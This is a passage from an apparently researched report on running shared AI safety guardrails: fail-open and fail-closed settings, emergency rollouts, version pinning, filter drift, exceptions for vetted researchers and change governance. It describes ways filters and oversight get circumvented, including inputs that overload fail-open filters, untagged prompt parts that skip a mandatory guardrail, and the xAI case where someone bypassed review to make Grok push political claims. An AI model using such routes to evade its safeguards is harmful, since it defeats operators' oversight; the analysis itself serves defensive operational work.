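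Operators should therefore decide before each release what would trigger a rollback and whether the old version would still be safe. Cloudflare already requires its teams to define the rollout plan, the signs that a release has failed and the steps to take if it does.

### What to do when the guardrail fails

Providers differ on whether a product should fail open or fail closed when its filter fails, and one provider may choose differently for different products. On Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable or returns an error. In Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, customers can choose, and the default is to reject the request. If a company used both, a single Model Armor outage could leave one of its assistants unfiltered and shut down the other.

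Microsoft's 2024 documentation describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the developer must check the response for an error message. This keeps products running, but it gives attackers a reason to look for inputs that overload the filter or slow it down.

The right setting depends on whether an unfiltered answer would do more harm than no answer. Reasonable choices might look like this:

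| Product | When the guardrail is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries for a company's own staff | Fail open and check the logs later | The users are known and the possible harm is small |
| Public image generator | Fail closed | Nobody can recall an abusive image, and waiting costs little |
| Clinic chat | Fail closed and pass the patient to a person | A bad answer and no answer could both be dangerous |
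| Coding agent with access to live systems | Let it read files but block changes | Most of the danger comes from its actions |

Before failing open or closed, Cloudflare's software now tries to keep using the last configuration that worked. This is a good default for guardrails when an update is faulty, but it doesn't help if the whole service is down. No failure setting helps when the guardrail returns a wrong score without an error, as Cloudflare's older software did when it gave all traffic a score of zero.

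### When misuse can't wait

The hardest releases are those that respond to an attack already under way. They seem to leave the operator with a dilemma:

1. Somebody is exploiting a gap in the guardrail, and every product that shares it has the same gap.
2. Attackers can move to any product that the operator has not yet fixed, so only an immediate change everywhere will stop them.
3. An immediate change everywhere reaches all products before anyone has seen its effects, so a fault in it can disrupt them all.
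4. The operator must therefore accept either continued misuse or the risk of a general failure.

Cloudflare's next outage, on December 5, 2025, looks like a clear example. While trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, the company sent an emergency change to its entire network within seconds. The change caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and engineers reversed it after about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

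But the protective change itself was going out gradually. The change that caused the outage only turned off an internal testing tool that could not handle the new settings. Engineers disabled the tool with an emergency switch they had never used on that type of rule, and this exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The case supports the third premise but not the second, because the attack did not require turning the tool off everywhere within seconds. Cloudflare later wrote that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary". The case also shows that operators need to test their emergency controls before they rely on them.

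The second premise is also weaker than it sounds, because a staged release can be fast. Suppose a guardrail handles a million harmless requests an hour, and an attack produces 100 harmful answers an hour, spread evenly across the guardrail's traffic. The operator could release a fix everywhere at once, or to 1% of traffic for 15 minutes, 10% for the next 15, 50% for the next 30 and then everyone. Suppose also that a faulty fix would block 20% of the harmless requests it checked, and that the operator would reverse it after 15 minutes.

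| | Everywhere at once | Staged over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in that hour if the fix works | 0 | about 72 |
| Harmless requests blocked if the fix is faulty | 50,000 | 500 |

Whether to spend the hour depends mostly on what the 72 answers contain. The operator should clearly spend it if they are insults, but move much faster if they are sexual images of children. Even five minutes on 1% of traffic would catch a fix that crashes the guardrail or blocks everything. The operator can also start with the products under attack, which reduces the harm done during the rollout, at least until attackers move to other products.

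The risk in the third premise is smaller for a rule that matches only one attack's distinctive wording. As a compromise, the operator can quickly release such a rule with an expiry date, then replace it with a fully tested update. Swanda and colleagues describe hand-written rules that similarly protect customers while Cisco retrains its classifiers, but they don't describe expiry dates for those rules.

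A narrow rule is usually the best available answer, but it can still be unsafe. CrowdStrike's file also contained patterns for recognising particular behaviour, and it crashed the software that read it. Even in an emergency, the operator therefore still needs to check that the guardrail can load the rule, run it on stored harmless prompts and try it on a small share of traffic for a few minutes. Attackers may also get around the rule by rewording their requests, so the full update is still necessary.

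The expiry date stops temporary rules from piling up. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected companies, including whether they had a plan to unwind changes made "just for now". Without one, guardrail operators could easily end up with dozens of forgotten rules, each blocking a few harmless requests.

But an expiry date is dangerous if the rule lapses before its replacement is ready. Retraining and testing a classifier can take weeks, so a rule that expires after three days would probably reopen the gap. A month is more realistic, and the operator should get a warning well before the end and deliberately choose whether to renew or remove the rule. Once the new classifier is live, the operator can run the old rule in shadow mode for a few days. If the rule still catches attacks that the classifier misses, the operator should keep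 it until another update closes the gap.

Some attacks take too many forms for a narrow rule to cover. The operator may then have to turn off the feature that attackers are using, such as editing photographs of real people, until a better filter is ready. Harmless users lose the feature too, but the operator knows exactly what they will lose.

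## Version pinning, notice and retirement

The operator of a guardrail controls its staged releases and rollbacks. The owner of a product that depends on the guardrail can control when a change takes effect only through version pinning, which means staying on a named version until the owner chooses to move. Without pinning, the owner can at best get advance notice. Providers differ widely on both pinning and notice, and "version" can mean quite different things.

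### What a version number covers

Oracle introduced guardrail version pinning to its cloud on May 26, 2026 (*Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI*, 2026). Developers can now name a guardrail version in each request. According to Oracle's *Guardrails for OCI Generative AI*, a version covers the guardrail's models, prompts and thresholds as well as its list of protections. Each response includes the guardrail's version number, so customers who keep logs can later find out which version blocked a message.

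The number has three parts:

| Part | What a change to it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major (first) | Existing protections behave differently or have a new interpretation | None listed |
| Minor (second) | New features, or improvements that leave existing behaviour alone unless the customer enables them | 1.1.0 (May 29, 2026) added image moderation |
| Patch (third) | Low-risk improvements that keep the meaning of existing protections | 1.0.1 (May 26, 2026) improved the accuracy of two filters |

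The patch number deserves the most suspicion, because a classifier can't become more accurate without deciding some items differently. Version 1.0.1 must therefore have changed what some products block. According to Oracle's developer reference, customers who pin "1.0" instead of "1.0.0" get the newest patch automatically. They can't compensate by adjusting a threshold, because the two filters return only 0 or 1. Oracle gave no error rates for the old and new versions, so customers have to measure the difference themselves.

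Oracle is less clear about which version customers get if they don't name one. It says the default version in one place and the latest version in another. Naming all three numbers is safest.

A numbered guardrail version on Amazon Bedrock saves the customer's own choices, such as which topics to forbid, but apparently not the classifiers that Amazon runs. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the customer's working draft, and AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* likewise describes it as a way to save a configuration. The customer can compare snapshots in a test window and switch between them.

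An upgrade in November 2025 illustrates the difference. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) announced that filters in the service's Standard tier could now find harmful content in code, including comments and variable names. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that the upgrade came "without requiring changes to existing configurations". A coding assistant that used a snapshot from October would therefore probably have started treating some code differently in November. AWS doesn't explicitly say that old snapshots changed, but this is the natural reading, since AWS updates the underlying models automatically.

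Amazon's customers have a coarser control, the choice between the Classic and Standard tiers, which AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* presents as a way to decide when to adopt new capabilities. A customer on Classic did not get the code upgrade. But Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, so it is of little use to a product with Thai users. AWS recommends moving to Standard in phases, starting with less critical work. One reason it gives for waiting is that a customer has tuned thresholds for Classic and not yet retested them.

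### Unexplained shifts on Azure

Microsoft Azure customers can also keep their filter settings fixed, but some have found that the results changed anyway. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, described one case on Microsoft's public forum on August 18. His program converted incident reports, some of which described injuries, into structured data. In July, Azure's filter blocked his prompt as suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the prompt passed consistently, although he had not changed the prompt, the model or the settings.

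Five passes in a row are unlikely to be due to chance, since they would happen only about 1% of the time if each attempt had an independent 60% chance of being blocked. Donoher was glad the prompt worked but asked for a timeline of updates, because another "stealth" change might bring the problem back.

Amira Bedhiafi replied nine days later that no public changelog existed and that Microsoft could tune the classifiers without changing the API version. Bedhiafi is a volunteer moderator and MVP, a title Microsoft gives to outside experts, so the reply was an informed opinion, not a company statement.

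In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, Lee (2026) reported a similar shift on January 28. Lee works for LG Electronics, whose application had received two requests in Korean, for the latest technology news and for news about Yemen. Azure had blocked both as high-severity violence but now rated them low severity and let them through. Lee asked whether the filter had become more accurate, had lost sensitivity or had a temporary fault, and whether customers could see a history of changes.

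The February 4 reply came from Manas Mohanty, whose label on the forum is "Microsoft External Staff Moderator". It is closer to an official answer than Bedhiafi's but less informative. Mohanty supplied filter settings that blocked the sensitive prompts and noted that the customer considered the case resolved. He did not say publicly whether the classifier had changed. A request for technology news is not violent, so for that example at least, the lower rating looks like an improvement, and stricter settings would be the wrong remedy.

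The two forum posts show that customers can't easily find out whether Microsoft has retrained a classifier or how often Azure's filters change. Neither post proves that a classifier was retrained. As of May 2026, Microsoft's list of Azure OpenAI updates included new filter features, such as personal data detection and an option to choose a filter configuration for each request, but no entry for a retrained classifier or a shift in severity ratings. The list is not the changelog that Donoher and Lee were looking for, though it applies to Azure's older portal, so a fuller record may exist elsewhere.

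Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* shows that Azure numbers and retires its API versions. Versioning protects a developer's code from changes in the format of requests and responses, but it doesn't necessarily keep the classifier the same. Lee's application was using a May 2024 API version when its results changed.

Poor records also make failures harder to diagnose. Khazraie Zamanpour (2026), in *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, reported that requests to every model suddenly began to fail on March 31. The public reply described replacing the existing filters with new ones as a workaround, but gave no cause. Without a stated cause, a customer can't tell whether the provider changed something or they made a mistake themselves.

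| What the customer fixes | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle version with all three numbers | Models, prompts and thresholds | Nothing until Oracle retires the version |
| Oracle version with two numbers | The features and the meaning of each protection | Individual decisions, with each patch |
| Amazon snapshot | The customer's settings | Probably Amazon's models |
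| Azure filter settings and API version | The customer's settings and the request format | Microsoft's classifiers, according to Bedhiafi |

### Perspective API, a filter nobody could pin

The best-documented case is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gave a comment a score from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", roughly how likely the comment was to drive people out of a discussion. It was free, fast and eventually available in 18 languages. Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

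Jigsaw retrained the model over the years, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But it offered neither version pinning nor a changelog. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not notify users of all of them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this affected published results. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings that researchers give to language models to test whether they continue with abuse. Perspective had scored the prompts by September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them with Perspective in February 2023 and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

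About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so roughly one prompt in ten changed category. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. A website that hid comments scoring above 0.5 could have become much more permissive without anyone there deciding that it should. The effect on ordinary comments was probably smaller, because the dataset's creators deliberately included many texts with high and middling scores.

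The new scores may well have been better. An early version of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, so some of the fall could reflect corrected mistakes. Checking this would require human labels as well as the old and new scores. The rescoring does show that scores from different dates were not comparable.

This affected HELM, a public leaderboard that compared 37 language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' stored answers in April 2023, when the leaderboard was about six months old. The measured share of toxic answers changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a developer choosing among the top few would have been misled less than one choosing from the middle.

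UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a similar problem. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its answers a few months after publication, its reported toxicity, averaged over the worst answer to each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that explained the drop. The original comparison had used older scores for rival methods, and rescoring every method made UDDIA look worse relative to its rivals.

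Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Apart from 18 critiques, they sorted the papers by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other toxicity detectors | 83 |
| To grade language models or test them for harmful output | 61 |
| To measure online discussion | 50 |
| To filter the text used to train language models | 29 |

When developers use a filter to clean training data, its mistakes can reach products that never call it. Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, so developers who removed flagged text trained their models on less of that dialect. If they then graded the models with Perspective, the results could not reveal the gap. Pinning the filter's version would not have removed this bias, but developers would have known which version had filtered which data.

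Jigsaw published far more about its filter, Perspective, than its competitors did about theirs. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of criticism Perspective received is therefore no evidence that it was worse.

### When a shared filter closes

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026. It stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

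Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, told users of its Perspective plugin to switch to a plugin based on general language models, which they described as more flexible and cheaper. But a forum that switches can't keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 from Perspective has no fixed equivalent in another system. The forum has to run both systems on its own comments and see where their results differ, which it can only do while Perspective still works. An operator that retires a filter should therefore keep it running alongside the replacement for some months, even if it gives no other help.

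Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, without the texts themselves. Researchers can compare future tools with these scores, but the archive doesn't cover a newspaper's own comments. Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to release its models for each language, its instructions to the people who labelled the training data, and its remaining data on how scores were distributed. Meta made a more orderly exit in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it.

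They propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, data and metric behind each result, and a version that people can pin and cite |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
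| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source software, separate from vendors and from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and labelling rules open to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity written with affected communities, with disagreements recorded |
| Accountability | Continuous audits, with published findings and remedies |
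| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that one departure cannot end the service |

The list is for a research instrument, and not all of it suits a guardrail that people are trying to defeat. Publishing the weights would let an attacker try thousands of rewordings in private. Contextuality would require more personal data about speakers and their targets, as Hartmann and colleagues recognise. They don't estimate what the successor would cost to run, and funding is probably the hardest problem on the list.

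Reproducibility and validity transfer much more easily, but Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that met both. They criticise OpenAI's moderation service for offering its current model under a name ending in "latest", because the model can then change without any change to a developer's code. A developer can avoid this by keeping a downloaded copy of an open classifier such as Llama Guard, which no other company can retrain or retire. But the developer then has to update the classifier against new attacks, and avoiding that work was much of the reason to share a guardrail.

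### Should a product be able to stay behind?

Pinning gives a product's owner time to test a new version, and to wait for a fix if it blocks too much. It also makes results repeatable, which would have been useful for HELM, and helps with audits. If a bank's customer complains in June about a message that the guardrail blocked in March, the bank may be able to find the responsible version in a log, but it can only rerun the decision if that version still exists.

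The most serious objection is that a pinned product keeps the old version's gaps. If developers had been able to stay on Fable 5's launch classifier, the bypass that Anthropic closed in July 2026 would have remained open in their products, and attackers would have had a strong reason to look for those products.

Pinning an old filter version is a more serious risk when its failures would harm people outside the business that chose to pin it. If a shop's chatbot swears at customers because of an old filter, most of the damage falls on the shop, which can reasonably accept that risk for a few months. But if the old filter lets someone get help with a dangerous pathogen, the victims had no part in the decision. The shop's preference for stable behaviour is a poor reason to expose them, so the filter's operator should not offer pinning for that kind of protection, or should offer it only for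 a very short time.

Old versions also take work to maintain. An operator that retrains every month and supports each version for six months has six versions running at once, and has to test an urgent fix on all of them. If the guardrail reads a backbone model's internal activity, the operator also has to keep the old backbone running.

The third objection is that notice helps attackers, a drawback Anthropic accepted when it made Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible. Advance notice of an unfixed gap is clearly dangerous. The objection is weaker for most other changes, because anyone who can use a product can resend last week's blocked requests and see what now gets through. Attackers have more reason to do this regularly than most honest customers, so they may learn of an unannounced change first.

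### Expiry dates, previews and notices

Operators can get much of the benefit of pinning without supporting old versions forever. AWS does this for its web application firewall, which screens website traffic using sets of rules that AWS or other companies maintain. Customers share these rules much as AI products share a safety filter.

AWS normally releases its own rules first as a candidate, then as a fixed version and finally as the default (AWS, 2026). Before the default changes, AWS notifies customers so that they can test the new version or pin the old one, which stays available until it expires. Once the provider schedules an expiry date, AWS stops new customers from choosing that version and shows existing users a countdown.

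According to AWS's *Version expiration for managed rule groups*, customers who miss the date keep their protection, because the firewall moves them from an expired version of AWS's own rules to the default. It also rejects other edits to their firewall settings until they choose a current version. Moving customers to the default is better for most products than a hard stop, though a product's behaviour may change when nobody is watching. Oracle tells customers they must leave a retired guardrail version to keep using the service, which suggests that requests naming that version will fail. The product would then fail open or fail closed, depending on how its developer set it up.

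Customers also need to know how long a version will remain available. In *Model Retirement Dates (On-Demand Mode)*, Oracle promises to keep some language models available for at least one month after the first replacement appears, and others for at least six. Oracle promises to support guardrail versions only "for a limited time". A hospital could therefore plan its move to a new model with some confidence but still be surprised when its filter version is retired.

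Pinning has to allow for emergencies. AWS says a provider of firewall rules may occasionally change even its fixed versions to counter a new threat. If a new default blocks far too much harmless traffic, AWS can restore the previous default, usually in under ten minutes. It then brings forward the faulty version's expiry date, since some customers may have pinned that version.

Letting products pin an AI guardrail's classifier but not its hand-written rules could make emergencies easier to handle. The operator could then send an urgent rule to every product while most decisions stayed the same. Cisco's separation of the classifier from the rules would allow this. Logs would need to record the versions of both so that an auditor could reproduce a decision.

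A preview period lets customers try a version before it becomes the default. Oracle's *GuardrailVersion* includes a "preview" state with its own date, though Oracle's main guide lists only active, deprecated and retired versions. A preview is most useful if a product can send the same prompts to both versions. A small product that would need months to collect enough new requests can run the comparison in a day if it has enough old ones stored and is allowed to keep them. For such a product, a two-week preview is more useful than three months' notice without access. The operator should skip the preview when fixing a gap that attackers are already using, because attackers could study the fix before it protected anyone.

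Notices vary greatly in how much information they give customers. In *Minor ML Update*, Merchia (2026) announced changes to the toxicity filter in Moveworks, an assistant for office workers, and promised "more reliable and consistent moderation". The new filter reached three tiers of customers on April 20, 22 and 24, but the post is dated April 30, and a link to the specific improvements followed on May 27. The post came too late for customers to prepare for the change, though they could use it to explain a shift that had already happened.

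A more useful notice would describe the effects of a change but not the filter's detection methods. It might read, "Version 2.4 becomes the default on March 3. In our tests it blocked 0.12% of harmless requests, up from 0.10%, and most of the increase was in questions about medicines." A clinic that reads this would know to test the new version, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about how to get past the filter.

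Where a provider offers none of this, customers can detect changes themselves. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that leaderboards keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A product that depends on the filter could run a fixed set of prompts every night. If an update flips 1 in 1,000 prompts of the kind used, a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one flip, and a set of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Borderline prompts flip more often, so a smaller set of those may be enough. They should be mostly harmless, because sending the same dangerous requests every night could get the account restricted. The customer also needs to run each prompt several times at the start. Otherwise, the varying results from a prompt like Donoher's, which the filter blocked only 60% of the time, would look like a new update every few days.

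## Who may change the guardrail and grant exceptions

Pinning and notice help a product's owner cope with changes that other people make to the filter, but they leave open who should make those changes and who may exempt a product from them. The person editing a shared filter may never have seen most of the products it affects.

### Five separate powers

Suppose a hospital complains that the filter blocks its nurses' questions about lethal doses. An engineer with full control could relabel such questions as harmless, retrain the classifier and release it the same afternoon. The engineer would mean only to fix a false alarm for the nurses, but the release would change the policy for every product on the filter, so users of a teenagers' chat app would get answers about lethal doses too.

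Five powers are involved in a change like this, and different people have good reasons to hold them:

| Power | Who might hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Safety and legal staff, after hearing from product owners | Tests can't settle what a product should forbid |
| Changing the classifier | The engineers who build it | The work takes technical skill, which gives no special authority over the policy |
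| Approving a release | A reviewer who did not work on the change | People tend to trust their own work |
| Granting an exception | Safety staff without sales targets | An account manager has a reason to say yes |
| Stopping a rollout | Anyone on call, including staff of dependent products | Waiting for permission lets the damage spread |

With the powers divided, safety staff could grant the hospital an exception without changing the policy. The engineers would build the exception, and the reviewer would check that the chat app's decisions had not changed.

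A company with three people on its guardrail team can't assign five roles to five different people. If it can separate only two powers, they should be changing the filter and approving the release, because a second person can catch both mistakes and deliberate tampering. Uber, for example, requires an independent reviewer to approve each policy change.

One person should be able to stop a rollout, but resuming it should require a new approval. Stopping should mean only that no more traffic moves to the new version. Switching off the filter, or restoring an old version with a known gap, is much more dangerous, so the operator should not let everyone on call do it.

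### Central control, product control or a common minimum

Under full central control, one team sets the same rules for every product. This is the easiest arrangement to test and audit, but it works badly when products have very different users, such as a homework helper and an anonymous chatbot. If each product's owner controls its filter, they can fit it to the product's traffic. However, a team rushing to launch may loosen the filter to stop complaints, and attackers can look for the product with the weakest settings.

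A common minimum is a compromise in which the central team sets rules that product teams may tighten but not loosen. It is probably the best default for a company with many products, but only if the minimum is narrow. A central team might reasonably forbid drug doses because they are dangerous in most of its products, but then the company's clinic chat can't work properly, and the clinic's team isn't allowed to loosen the rule. A better test for including a topic is whether the company would refuse it in every product it might plausibly build, as it would with sexual images of children but not with drug doses.

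A tighter filter also isn't always safer. A crisis helpline that blocks every mention of suicide, for example, fails the people it is supposed to help. So even if products may tighten the filter freely, somebody still has to check what they block.

Amazon's company-wide enforcement, which became generally available in April 2026, is a common minimum of this kind. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written for the January preview, explains the setup. An administrator in the company's management account creates a guardrail, saves a numbered version and gives the member accounts permission to use it. The administrator then names that version in a policy and attaches the policy to the whole organisation, a department or a single account. The guardrail checks every call those accounts make to a model through Bedrock.

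Member accounts can't edit the fixed version, and by default nobody can delete a guardrail while a policy enforces it. A department can add a guardrail for its own account, and a developer can add another to an individual request. All three guardrails then run, and where they overlap, the most restrictive control applies. The central team chooses the settings, but Amazon decides when to update the classifiers behind them.

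Central enforcement also gives one administrator the power to break many products at once. A wrong guardrail identifier in the policy can leave accounts unable to use Bedrock's models. Enforcement doesn't support a type of check called an automated reasoning policy, and according to AWS, including one causes failures when the products run. Calls to models that don't support guardrails, such as embedding models, also return an error. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, so a company could protect its chatbots and accidentally disable its document search. The administrator can avoid most of these failures by attaching the policy to one test account first.

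The opposite mistake is to let developers choose what the filter checks. Bedrock lets developers tag the parts of a prompt that a guardrail should check, so a developer could leave the dangerous part untagged. The administrator can prevent this by setting the guardrail to ignore the tags. AWS recommends this in its preview instructions, but the sample policy beside them uses the tags. An administrator who copied the sample unchanged would have a mandatory filter that developers could partly avoid.

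Each enforced guardrail also counts against the usage quota of the account that calls the model. A busy product could therefore hit its limit because the central team added a check, even if the check never blocked anything. The product's owner needs to know about a new central rule before it takes effect.

### How customers get looser filters

On Azure, customers can adjust the filter within limits but need Microsoft's approval to go further. According to an older version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, every customer could choose low, medium or high severity thresholds and turn jailbreak detection on or off, but needed approval to turn the main content filters partly or fully off.

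Microsoft restricts modified guardrails to customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and they have to request approval through a form. Under the older instructions, only customers managed by an account team could apply, and it was not possible at the time to become one. A small company could therefore have been unable to request a looser filter even if it had an excellent reason.

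The restriction has some merit, since an account team knows who its customers are and can ask what they are building. But having an account team mostly reflects a company's commercial relationship with Microsoft, so it is a poor measure of how much the company needs an exception or how safely it would use one.

Two posts on Microsoft's forum show the process from the customer's side. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a user called nonplasmic (2025) reported applying to have the filters removed completely after "constant problems" and being turned down. The post gives no reason. In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, Rehman (2025) reported that the default filter sometimes blocked or altered phone numbers, which left his company's text messages with missing or wrong details. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff suggested trying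 a custom filter with different severity levels and, if that failed, applying for modified filtering.

The moderator blamed the default medium-severity thresholds. That is doubtful, because those thresholds cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, not phone numbers. Before a customer asks for an exception, somebody should find out which rule is blocking its requests. Otherwise the customer may get a looser violence filter and still have its phone numbers blocked.

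Anthropic grants exceptions by subject. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic describes the program's safeguards for Mythos 5.1 as designed for professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. A vaccine researcher could therefore get help with virology without also being allowed to use the models to write software exploits.

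This helps people whom the August biology update left out. Three weeks after that update, Anthropic was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, but it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models for professional work. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, only a set of US organisations had access, so an equally careful laboratory in Kenya or Brazil had to wait.

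Vetting users replaces some of the protection that the filter gave. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic writes that it manually vets users who get models without certain classifier restrictions, checking their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. The security check matters because anyone who steals a vetted account gets the less restricted model. OpenAI has a similar programme for select life science institutions that have service agreements with it. It considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do, and gives approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics.

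Neither company gives a rate of misuse among vetted users in these descriptions, so it is hard to judge how well the vetting works. The principle is still sound, because an exception for a few thousand researchers exposes far fewer people to risk than loosening the filter for everyone, and it helps the researchers more than a small general improvement would.

### Exceptions multiply the versions to test

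Every exception creates another version of the guardrail that an update can break. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access for security professionals on October 6, each with reduced blocking classifiers. All three include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. If the safeguards differ at every tier, that makes nine combinations of model and safeguards, plus three more for ordinary users of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

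If customers could hold any of these with or without the biology exception, the total would double to 24. Comparing old and new versions on 15,700 harmless prompts, one of the sample sizes worked out earlier for detecting a doubled false positive rate, takes 31,400 evaluations for one combination and about 750,000 for all 24. The count grows quickly because each independent yes-or-no exception doubles it:

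| Independent exceptions | Possible combinations | Pairs of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |

An operator doesn't have to test combinations of exceptions that no customer holds, but it does need an up-to-date list of who holds which exception. That list is hard to keep current when several teams can grant exceptions. Anthropic, for example, also told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

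If an exception changes only a threshold or an action, the operator can score each prompt once with the old classifier and once with the new one, then apply every customer's rules to the stored scores. An exception that uses a separately trained classifier needs its own run. Operators should therefore prefer exceptions based on thresholds and actions where these are precise enough. Often they won't be, because a virologist's ordinary question and a weapon-maker's can get similar scores, and making the filter less sensitive to all biology questions would let both through.

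The operator needs test prompts from the people who hold the exception. Prompts about medical symptoms and homework won't show whether an update has started blocking vaccine research again. Each exception also needs an owner and an expiry date, because the researcher who justified it may leave and the next update to the main filter may make it unnecessary.

### An unauthorised change at xAI

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. A user who asked why business software is hard to replace could get an answer about attacks on farmers.

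xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. Somebody had edited the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a code review process for such edits, but it "was circumvented in this incident". The company reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and promised three controls:

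1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
2. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

This case of failed approval is useful because one person can edit a blocklist or a written policy as easily as a system prompt. It provides no evidence about error rates or thresholds, because a system prompt tells the model how to behave and, unlike a classifier, doesn't score content.

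The second control is the most important, because only it would stop a bad edit from reaching users. xAI had already had one warning. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved edit. By May, the company had a review process, but somebody got around it. xAI did not say who did it or how, so outsiders can't tell whether the new checks would block the same method.

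The published prompt history soon proved incomplete. After a later incident in which Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI quoted the line in the system prompt that it blamed. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line was missing from the published history. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically with each deployment instead of by hand. A guardrail operator may not want to publish its blocklist, since attackers would read it, but it should still record its internal history automatically, because engineers who have to remember to log each edit will probably miss the most important ones.

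### What existing rules require

CM-3, a control on configuration changes, is the rule that best fits individual filter updates, though it was not written for AI. It appears in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. Under CM-3, an organisation must decide which types of change it will control, review each proposed change for its effects on security and privacy, and approve or reject it. It must also document the decision, keep the record and monitor what happens. An enhancement to CM-3 requires testing before the organisation completes a change. Another NIST control optionally requires two people to authorise a change, which might have stopped the edit at xAI.

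US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, and CM-3 is part of the standard set of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems. Companies can adopt the catalogue voluntarily, or a contract may require them to. CM-3 applies to threshold or blocklist edits only if the organisation includes them among the changes it controls. The review it requires covers security and privacy, so an agency could comply fully without checking whether an update blocks harmless medical questions.

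The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A signatory must report to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification.

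The code lists filters on inputs and outputs as possible safety measures, so removing a biology classifier could easily trigger an update. Correcting a filter that blocks questions about giraffes would not trigger one. If a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. It is less clear that this deadline applies when the company changes a separate filter but not the model.

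California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Retraining a filter changes neither the framework nor the model, so most updates fall outside these duties. An update could still break the law if it removed a protection that the company promised in its framework.

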